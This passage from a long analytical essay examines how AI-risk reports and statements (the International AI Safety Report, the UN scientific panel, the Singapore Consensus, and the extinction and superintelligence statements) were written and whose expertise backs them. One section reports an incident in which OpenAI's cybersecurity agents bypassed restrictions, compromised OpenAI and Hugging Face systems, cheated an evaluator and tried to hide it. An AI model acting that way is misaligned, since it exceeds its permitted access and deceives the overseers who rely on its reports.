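The definition of loss of control also affected which experts seemed competent to judge it. The section covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. A footnote excludes the "passive" kind, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in charge, though a later section on human autonomy covers part of it. Sociologists, economists and political scientists would have more to say about passive loss of control than about deceptive models. Excluding it made the section easier to write but moved the subject closer to computer science.

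### Why economists disagree about jobs

In the section on the labor market, Bengio and colleagues handle disagreement in a similar way, first reporting what researchers have measured. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones involve tasks that AI could affect. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but narrower studies found losses, especially for young workers in the most exposed occupations. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%.

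Economists disagree more about the future. Some expect modest effects, while others argue that wages and employment could fall a lot if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. These positions need not conflict, because the second applies only if AI becomes that capable. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different assumptions about AI's future abilities and partly to different assumptions about whether it will create new kinds of work for people. Economists are well placed to study whether new work will appear, since earlier technologies both created and destroyed jobs.

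The project had good people to check the economics. Acemoglu, a senior adviser, is known for predicting modest gains from AI. Anton Korinek, who has modeled economies in which machines can do all human work, and the labor economist David Autor were informal reviewers. The contributor lists do not show whether any of them read the section. If they did, economists with quite different expectations had a chance to object.

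It is less clear who was competent to judge the joining claim, which is that economists disagree because they make different assumptions about AI. One could test this by asking economists for their assumptions and predictions and checking whether the two are correlated. Bengio and colleagues cite no such study, or any other source for the claim, although most of the surrounding sentences have a reference. The claim is plausible, and economists reading the draft could have said whether it fit their own views. But economists who shared the same assumptions about AI might still disagree about how fast firms would adopt it, which Bengio and colleagues list as a separate factor.

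Such explanations have changed easily since the interim report, in which Bengio traced differing views about several risks, including job losses and loss of control, to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what steps society would take and how well those steps would work. Two years later, society's response hardly features in the explanations for disagreement about job losses or loss of control. Field's survey suggests that unfamiliarity with ideas from AI safety may be another cause. These explanations could all be true, and a study comparing them would be more useful to governments than another list of opinions.

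The 2026 edition's chapter on capabilities includes forecasts and four scenarios from the OECD, which range from stagnation to faster progress by 2030. Economists could use these scenarios to connect their work with forecasts about AI, much as climate modelers use the IPCC's emissions scenarios. For example, they could estimate what would happen to wages under stagnation and under acceleration. But the labor section does not go through the scenarios, so a minister who reads both parts has to combine them alone.

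### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2025 edition covered 13 kinds of risk, and the next covers eight. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. They explain that a careful review is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the new UN panel, can cover the broader effects.

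A shorter list of topics makes it easier to find someone competent for each. Only about half of the 2025 writers returned in 2026. Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that language models use, and Deborah Raji, known for auditing biased facial-recognition software, were among those who did not. Perhaps the team no longer needed their expertise once it had dropped those subjects. It would be more worrying if the team had dropped the subjects because the experts left, but there is no evidence of that.

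However, some of the excluded topics bear on the risks the report still covers. If most hospitals and banks depend on one company's AI model, a fault in that model could harm all of them at once, and an AI system that escaped control would have more to exploit. The 2025 edition covered such single points of failure under market concentration. Bengio still cares about the subject, and complained to Transformer that people pay too little attention to how AI could help companies build monopolies and politicians tighten their hold on power. India's technology minister writes in his foreword to the 2026 edition that the report reviews concentration of power, but the contents page lists no section on it.

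### The missing American signature

The 2025 panel included a nominee from the United States Department of Commerce. The United States gave feedback on drafts of the 2026 edition, but Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that it had declined to support the final version. Bengio had counted 30 countries on the panel in the November update. By February there were 29, and the United States is the only country on the 2025 list missing from the new one.

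The American government has not said whether it objected to the text or was pulling out of international projects in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The February 2024 rules let panel members record that they disagreed with a passage but provided no way to record that a government had withdrawn or why, and the contributor list omits the United States.

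The decision probably had little effect on the quality of the science, since the team lost at most one reviewer among dozens. American academics stayed on as writers and advisers, and American companies still reviewed the draft. But the decision weakened the report's claim to be a shared starting point for governments, because most of the leading AI developers are American. The disclaimer had already stated that the report need not represent the views of supporting governments. A government's support therefore means only that it considers the exercise worthwhile, and withholding support does not show that it rejects the findings.

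### What it means to contribute

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* took many of its proposals from the International AI Safety Report and similar documents, then revised them after several rounds of comments. This suggests the report is influential, but the two documents do not independently confirm each other. Bengio sat on the Singapore steering committee, as did Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, three senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition. Counting both documents as separate support for a claim would be like counting two of the physicists in Hardwig's example who had relied on the same calculation.

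Universities treat a place on the contributor list as an achievement. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) publicized the Princeton researchers who worked on the first full edition. They deserve the credit, but readers may mistake it for endorsement. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan is a well-known critic of such warnings. Both were senior advisers in 2025 and 2026, so readers can't take the advisers' names as support for a single view of catastrophe.

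In November 2026, Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani published their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Narayanan had advised on all three editions of the International AI Safety Report, Bommasani had helped to write all three, and Kapoor had helped to write the last two. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They consider making society more resilient the most neglected defense.

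Little of this contradicts the 2026 edition, which has a section on resilience and warns that organizational obstacles may slow the spread of AI. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position on how capability, institutions and risk are related, which the report mostly avoids doing. They could therefore contribute to it without accepting anyone else's position. Their names on the report are good evidence that critics of the more alarming forecasts had a chance to correct the text, but don't show how likely its contributors think a catastrophe is.

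## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a standing panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. Its 40 members write an annual report for governments, and shorter briefs when they see a need. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. Most of the members are from a single field, although they come from every region of the world.

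### How the UN chose the members

Resolution 79/325, which set up the panel, passed by consensus. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The selection criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions, sexes, and developed and developing countries, "with due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may have the same nationality. The 19 women and 21 men elected their co-chairs at the first meeting, on March 3.

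Governments have little formal say after that. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The UN does not review or approve their findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026) records that the General Assembly heard a briefing on the panel on June 19, twelve days before the first report came out, but the briefing did not give governments a veto.

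The rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but the public can't see these disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noting that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The panel also names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each gave. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of undue influence. Virginia Dignum herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

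The official list of members gives a rough picture of their interests. It includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and the chair of the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy. The United Nations nonetheless introduced the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". That can describe how they have promised to behave on the panel, but not their employment.

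### Mostly computer scientists

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page gives a short biography of each member. Sorting them by main field gives this count:

| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science and AI | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Children's rights in digital settings | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |

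The count is rough because some members' work spans AI and other fields. Aleksandra Korolova, for example, is a professor of both computer science and public affairs, and studies how AI affects society. The economist, Leslie Teo, now leads the development of a language model for Southeast Asia, and the physician, Bilal Mateen, is chief AI officer of a health organization.

The panel has far more machine-learning researchers than it needs to assess the main component claims about AI catastrophe. Lior Rokach applies machine learning to cybersecurity, and Teo can cover economics, but the panel has no political scientist or biologist. A physician can follow research on pathogens but may not know how hard they are to grow. The International AI Safety Report has two biosecurity specialists among its writers and several economists among its advisers and reviewers, so the UN panel is less qualified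 on these subjects.

The UN describes the members' backgrounds as core technical AI, applied AI and safety, and AI policy, ethics and impact. These are all kinds of expertise in AI, so the Secretary-General could balance them without recruiting anyone who mainly studies microbiology or political science, although the 2,600 applicants probably included a suitable biologist.

### A report in three months

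The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on July 1. Its members had about three months between their first meeting and the report's deadline. They met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. Three United Nations University staff members helped draft and edit the text, following the panel's instructions on substance. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO. The panel describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that most outside criticism was to come after publication.

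The panel presents its findings in seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel's report does not identify who wrote about each of its seven domains. It lists all 40 members together at the front, and the panel as a whole takes responsibility for the content. A reader can't find out whether Teo wrote the pages on economics or Rokach those on security. Eight broader findings precede the seven domains, including that AI agents are a "step change" for governance. These findings combine material from several domains, so they contain many of the claims that connect different fields, and they are also unsigned.

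The economics pages are among the best, even though the panel has only one economist. The panel presents very different forecasts. Cautious economists expect AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by less than 1% over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and others made forecasts under different AI scenarios. Most of the disagreement was among people considering the same scenario.

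The International AI Safety Report attributes economists' disagreement about jobs partly to their different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. If that were the main reason, people in the survey who assumed the same progress in AI should have largely agreed. The survey figures the panel gives are about productivity up to 2030 rather than jobs, so they don't refute the claim, but they are better evidence than the report offered for it.

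The panel seems to have misdescribed a number from the same survey. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity by 2030, but according to the footnote, 1.2% is productivity growth from all sources. The difference matters because the number appears beside the cautious estimate of under 1% in ten years, which is about AI's contribution alone. An economist checking the page would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

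### Facts that changed on the way to the summary

Other claims changed between parts of the preliminary report. In the pages on science, the panel writes that "self-driving" laboratories, in which software runs the experiments, have produced data on materials more than ten times faster. The executive summary describes this as a tenfold increase in the speed of discovering materials, but a laboratory can collect data ten times faster without discovering useful materials ten times faster.

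In its economics pages, the panel writes that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the summary, it gives the figure as "over 60%" and the year as 1945, and omits the United States. The panel also writes that most targets of deepfake pornography are women, but elsewhere that 99% of all deepfake videos target women and girls. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a box a page later about deepfakes of politicians.

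These slips are far less serious than the IPCC's date for the Himalayan glaciers, but they look like the same kind of accident, in which somebody copies or shortens a sentence and nobody who knows the source reads the new version. An executive summary is the part ministers are most likely to read. Having a named author for each domain check the summary's statements about it would have taken a few hours.

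### Where the panel reports disagreement

The General Assembly asked the panel to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. In the report's disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably meaning "unanimous") and add that no member has to endorse every point. The report contains no dissenting notes or confidence ratings. Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures disagreements the panel should have made visible.

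The objection is fair for some subjects but not for economics, where the panel lays out the rival forecasts and what might explain them. The panel also lists areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and the danger that AI will help terrorists cause a pandemic. In discussing the pandemic risk, it writes that "studies show" AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but doesn't cite a study at that point. It does admit that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

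That list, which the panel presents only as examples, doesn't include loss of control. In its finding on AI agents, the panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. The finding doesn't mention that many experts doubt AI systems will ever become capable of escaping control, a dispute that takes up much of the corresponding section in the International AI Safety Report. The panel was more open about disagreement over wages, where it has one specialist, than over AI agents, where it has dozens. Perhaps the computer scientists thought they should defer to others on economics but could speak for themselves about AI. If so, they were right to defer on economics, but expertise in machine learning doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

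### The brief on OpenAI's agents

The panel published its first thematic brief on September 21, 2026. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity had bypassed their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without anyone directing the individual steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists its evidence as disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, and wider research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that OpenAI itself had engaged METR, and that METR had said explicitly that it would answer a specific set of questions and not look for every root cause. The panel therefore had better evidence of what the agents did than of why the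 company's safeguards failed.

In announcing the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that it separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. Its main claims need quite different experts:

| Claim | Basis | Members who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents got past their restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it | The incident | Specialists in AI engineering and security, such as Qinghua Lu and Rokach |
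| Training can produce goals that nobody intended | The incident and earlier research | Many, including Bengio and the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf |
| A failure could spread across borders and make AI safety a matter of collective security | A possible future | No specialist in international relations |
| Methods from aviation and nuclear power could help | Practice in those industries | No specialist in either |
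| Humans could lose control of more capable agents | A possible future | Perhaps nobody anywhere |

The panel gave no probability or date for severe loss of control, and added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. It presented the methods from other industries as options for governments, in keeping with its mandate not to recommend policies.

The panel is less careful in its press release. It says the immediate lesson is that someone overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. It concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A single breach that people stopped can't establish that, even with supporting research. The claim covers security engineering, machine learning and company behavior, and the panel doesn't say which members made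 it.

The release also quotes Bengio saying that the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". He may well be right, but he is also co-president of LawZero, which is developing a different kind of AI. The press release does not mention LawZero, though his official biography does.

The panel defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report. The panel's definition requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system, while the report's requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The breach at Hugging Face comes much closer to meeting the panel's definition than the report's. A minister who reads that both warn of loss of control could easily assume they mean the same thing.

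The panel was right to publish the brief as an "advance unedited version". It has promised to post updated versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones available, so anyone will be able to see which claims it changes.

### The critics

Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why. Some of its best-known members study these subjects, so readers can't tell whether the panel weighed the alternatives or simply wrote about what its members knew. The panel says only that it chose "some of the most pressing" issues. With 32 computer scientists among its members, it has a particular need to explain that choice.

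The critics' stronger claim, that the harms of existing AI get much less attention, is harder to accept. One of the eight broad findings in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is mainly about AI agents. Others deal with the concentration of AI in a few firms, languages that AI serves badly, disinformation and the rights of children. The complaint applies better to the report's publicity. On its web page for the report, the panel says the "central warning" is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities.

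Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of relying on the kind of evidence it distrusts. The panel warns that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, but it uses benchmark scores and estimates from developers and organizations close to them. For example, a box about Anthropic's Mythos model cites the company's own announcement of the project in which it used the model to find software flaws. There may be no better source for a model that the public can't use, and some of the panel's figures come from Epoch AI and METR, which do not sell AI models. The panel could have met most of the objection by stating next to each figure who produced it.

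The third criticism concerns the panel's definition of AI, which Salvaggio (2026) compares with earlier ones in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is designed by people to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both references to people in 2023, and the EU restored the reference to design in 2024. The panel's definition refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio attributes this to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that leaving people out of the definition makes it easier to overlook who is responsible.

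He gives no direct evidence that Bengio shaped the wording, and the OECD had removed "human-defined" long before the panel existed. He also acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. Still, one would expect this omission from authors who mostly study how AI systems work, and a lawyer would have been more likely to ask who set the objectives.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar criticism of the brief in October, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel presented a company's failure as a mystery about machines. They want governments to rely on existing liability law, which can be applied without settling the dispute about catastrophe. The panel had discussed liability but saw difficulties in proving causation,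 defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm.

The two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI may have been careless even if nobody knows how to train agents that never look for harmful shortcuts. Liability would give firms a reason to be more careful, but not a method for training such agents. The critics have a stronger case about the panel's language. According to them, the panel compares the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a psychological term, and writes that, for the good of their group, agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". No member's official biography mentions psychology. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh could have advised on such wording, and the brief does include a note that words like "seek" and "try" don't imply humanlike minds. But the critics also go slightly outside their own field when they call it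 well known that AI systems have no intentions, since philosophers still argue about what an intention is.

### When regional balance adds competence

The best argument for the panel is that it gives all governments a text they had some part in commissioning. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs described it as a common baseline for governments everywhere, not only for the few countries where companies develop AI. The preliminary report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Governments are more likely to use an assessment if they don't suspect that a few rich countries wrote it.

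Choosing members by region can also add expertise. The panel reports that translation software has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". People who work with neglected languages are the ones who find such errors. Two members, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai, co-wrote studies the panel cites on how badly AI serves many languages. Vukosi Marivate has co-founded organizations that develop AI in Africa. The panel is probably more competent on this subject than the International AI Safety Report.

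Nationality is only a rough guide to that kind of knowledge. The members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities. This may help the panel understand the leading AI companies, but these members are not necessarily the best people to say how AI is affecting schools in Dakar or Riga. Nationality hardly matters for other questions, such as how hard it is to grow a virus. A panel with 40 nationalities would still need a virologist to answer that.

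The panel can add expertise without losing the legitimacy it gets from the balance among its 40 members. It may form working groups and informally consult outside experts, such as biologists, political scientists and safety engineers. Readers would benefit most if the panel named these experts and published their comments. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

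### Two reports that share people and sources

At least four of the 40 members also contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to its contributor lists. Bengio chaired the report, Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel. A fifth member, Hoda Heidari, helped write the 2025 edition. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the scientific panel's secretariat, represented the UN on the 2025 edition's advisory panel.

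Four of the panel's 40 members can't outvote the rest, but the panel also used the International AI Safety Report as a source. Its report cites the 2026 edition in at least seven places, under two reference numbers, as if it were two publications. One idea the panel borrowed is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on AI before the evidence is good or wait until it may be too late. The UN's web page presents this dilemma as a challenge identified in the panel's report. Someone who reads both reports may take the idea's appearance in the second as confirmation of the first.

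As with the Singapore Consensus, the second report adds little independent support for a claim it took from the first. The other 36 members could have objected, so their acceptance is some evidence for the claim, especially if it is about machine learning. Their acceptance is much weaker evidence for a claim about biological weapons, because none of them was well placed to find a mistake in it.

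## Joint papers and signed statements on AI safety

AI experts also publish joint documents without a mandate from governments. Since 2023 they have signed one-sentence statements, written a paper for *Science* and agreed on research priorities at two conferences in Singapore. People who sign a statement only have to agree with it, while authors have to answer for what they wrote.

### One sentence about extinction

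The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is a single 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it required no research or writing. The Center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, verified the signers by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

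The Center labels 30 of the first 50 names on its list "AI Scientists" and 20 "Other Notable Figures". The labels only roughly match people's fields, since the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh counts as an AI scientist. The other figures include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Laurence Tribe and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. Kane knows a lot about the danger of nuclear war, but none of the 50 has a job title that suggests expertise in infectious disease. The comparison with pandemics therefore had less expert support than readers might assume from the length of the list.

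The sentence leaves out almost everything the signers might have disagreed about. It contains no probability, date or policy, and The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of 'extinction' from AI technology should be 'global priority'* (2023) pointed out that it didn't specify what might become extinct. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it alongside someone who feared that AI systems would escape human control.

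### Twenty-five authors in *Science*

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made a much longer case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They argue that AI systems able to pursue goals on their own could cause large-scale harm or escape human control, and that safety research and government oversight are far behind. Nineteen of the 25 authors are computer scientists. The other six are the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, the political scientist Gao Qiqi, and the policy researchers Xue Lan and Ashwin Acharya.

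The authors' version of the paper has no contribution statement, so one can only match its claims to the people who seem best able to judge them:

| Claim | Field | Closest authors |
|---|---|---|
| Training can give AI systems goals that nobody intended | Machine learning | Most of the 25 |
| AI systems could plant security flaws in software and exploit them | Computer security | Dawn Song |
| Competition may force companies and armies to cut back human checks on AI | Economics | Hadfield |
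| AI systems could gain people's trust and influence decision-makers | Psychology | Kahneman |
| Governments should prepare to license very capable systems | Law and policy | Hadfield, Xue, Gao, Acharya |
| AI systems could deploy biological weapons | Biology | None |
| Unchecked progress could end in human extinction | No single field | Perhaps nobody |

The match is best for law and policy, where the paper cites research by Hadfield and Xue on how to regulate new technology. The economic claim has weaker support, from two papers written largely by computer scientists, three of whom (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell) are among the paper's own 25 authors. Hadfield may well have checked the claim, but an economist who studies how firms compete could have added evidence on when competition makes them skimp on safety.

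Kahneman spent his career studying how people misjudge evidence and risk, so he was well placed to assess how an AI system might win someone's trust and to judge the paper's remark that overconfidence leads developers to cut corners. But none of the paper's 95 references is to his work, and those nearest the passage on trust are to papers about AI systems. He died about two months before the paper came out, and readers can't tell what he contributed.

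"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives no source for its claim that unchecked progress could end in extinction. The claim is easy to accept because the word "could" commits the paper to very little. The paper also says that researchers lack consensus on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, yet it calls itself a "short consensus paper", so the consensus must be among its 25 authors. As evidence that researchers have warned of extreme risks, it cites the 2023 extinction statement, which at least seven of the 25 had signed.

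They reached agreement partly by choosing proposals that don't depend on a forecast. For example, they want strict rules to take effect automatically if AI reaches certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slows. People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will reach those capabilities can support the same rule. They also ask big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to spending on capabilities but give no calculation for the figure.

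### The Singapore Consensus

Far more people contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an agenda published after a conference in April 2025. An eight-member planning committee prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and at least 13 other sources, including research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The committee sent the draft to all of the more than 100 attendees, who came from 11 countries, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for a Singaporean government agency.

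The agenda groups technical research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how much harm an AI system could do and how likely it is, and ways for outside auditors to test systems securely.
- **Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- **Control** covers monitoring systems after their release and intervening when something goes wrong. In 2025 it also included research on helping society adapt.

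Most of the participants build, test or regulate AI. The listed contributors attended and had a chance to comment, but a name on the list doesn't show that the person checked the text. They took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's name doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. One caption says that a filter blocking questions about biological weapons could belong to either of two areas, depending on whether the filter counts as part of the AI system. By the document's own definitions, these should be development and control, but the caption gives risk assessment as one of them. The error is harmless, but it remained after several rounds of comments open to more than 100 contributors.

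The organizers made agreement easier by excluding research on AI policy, which removed many of the questions on which Chinese and American participants, or companies and their regulators, were most likely to disagree. The writers also explained how they used each term without claiming that their usage was better than anyone else's. They highlighted research that competitors could safely share, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

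A second conference in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It adds societal resilience as a fourth research area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. It still excludes policy research. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving each agent no more access than it needs.

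The new edition also contains forecasts, which are much harder to agree on than research topics. One is that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". That sentence has no citation, and the contributor list includes no obvious biologist. The contributors had gathered to discuss research priorities, and some may have accepted the warning because it supported a priority they shared. A reader could easily take it as a forecast by more than 100 experts.

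### A ban with many possible reasons

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, including scientists, politicians and celebrities. The total later passed 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

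The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported. They did not have to agree on why superintelligence should be banned. The organizers put the possible reasons in a separate paragraph above the signatures. That paragraph, reproduced in *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), lists people losing their economic value and threats to civil liberties, national security and human survival.

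The statement leaves out how governments would enforce a ban and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The second omission could cause trouble because AI companies, which would have an interest in the answer, employ many of the relevant scientists. Governments would need some way to distinguish a consensus based on evidence from one reached for other reasons.

### When does agreement indicate knowledge?

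The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders who can't check a claim may rely on experts' agreement about it when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. The experts might instead have been lucky, shared a bias, or agreed for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as protecting their profession. Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make these other explanations less likely.

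The experts must share standards of evidence and mean roughly the same thing by their key terms. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, where delegates apparently agreed on phrases such as "women's empowerment" because each could interpret them differently. Signatories could likewise agree on "the risk of extinction from AI" while interpreting it differently. The Singapore documents do better on vocabulary because they have a glossary, but that doesn't give experts shared standards of evidence. The evaluation of AI systems is an immature field, according to the 2026 edition, and rigorous risk assessment for frontier AI is an open challenge, according to the *Science* paper. Experts who haven't agreed on how to assess a risk can't have met Miller's condition for a claim about its size.

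Miller also requires several kinds of evidence that seem to point the same way. The extinction statement is only 22 words long and offers none. The *Science* paper offers a good deal for some of its component claims. For example, it cites mathematical arguments, experiments with game-playing agents and tests of language models to support the claim that AI systems can end up with unintended goals. It offers no comparable range of evidence that such goals would lead to a catastrophe.

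Finally, the group must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study that all turn out to have had tobacco funding. Anyone who learned this would doubt the consensus, however good the studies looked. The signers of the extinction statement have mixed interests. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might benefit if people thought their products were immensely powerful, but they could also lose a lot from strict regulation. Retired professors such as Andrew Barto have less at stake. A shared bias is harder to rule out, because people who have devoted their careers to AI may overestimate how much it will matter, for good or ill.

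By this measure the superintelligence statement looks best, since its signers differ in politics, religion and profession. But diversity helps only if the signers have examined the evidence, and most of those 50,000 probably haven't. Different biases can also lead people to the same wrong answer. For about thirty years, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the cause was usually a bacterium. Three independent influences supported this mistake: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology made it seem implausible, and drug companies earned more from treatments that patients had to keep taking.

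Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports an objection from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga. Stegenga argues that what matters is whether a group considers all the available evidence and assesses it by strict methods. Diversity often helps with this, but in his view it isn't necessary, and too much of it can make the assessment less rigorous. If Stegenga is right, publishing the evidence behind an AI statement would strengthen it more than recruiting another celebrity to sign it.

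### A thousand signatures and five sources

Signers who all rely on the same few people add little to the case for a claim, just as physicists add little when they accept a colleague's calculation without redoing it. Miller recounts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a group that blindly follows a guru. According to Goldman, another person's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

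Suppose 1,000 people consider whether a claim is true, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will almost certainly be right, according to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. But suppose they take their opinions from five independent sources, each with 200 followers and a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right only if at least three of the sources are, which happens about 68% of the time. A statement signed by all 1,000 would be no stronger evidence than the opinions of the five sources.

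The same thing happens outside AI. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024) examined claims about COVID-19 science on Twitter for which the number of posts gave a misleading impression of how many scientific studies supported them. Its sample may not represent Twitter users in general, and it counted studies without judging their quality.

Nobody has counted the sources behind the AI statements, but the same people appear in several of them. Six of the eight members of the first Singapore planning committee co-wrote the *Science* paper: Bengio, Maharaj, Russell, Song, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. Four of those six are also among the first 50 signers of the extinction statement. Sören Mindermann, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, helped write both editions of the Singapore Consensus. These documents therefore aren't independent confirmation of one another, and neither are the two international reports.

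Most signers are not blind followers. Their agreement, like that of the UN panel's members, adds some evidence for a claim if they could have rejected it, but mostly on subjects they know.

Miller also thinks Goldman's rule undervalues teamwork. People who divide a problem depend on one another, yet they often get better results than people who work alone, as the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example did. But this defense works only for people who divided the work. The *Science* paper may have involved such a division, and the Singapore document did to some extent, but the people who signed the two statements contributed only their agreement.

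### What a united front can hide

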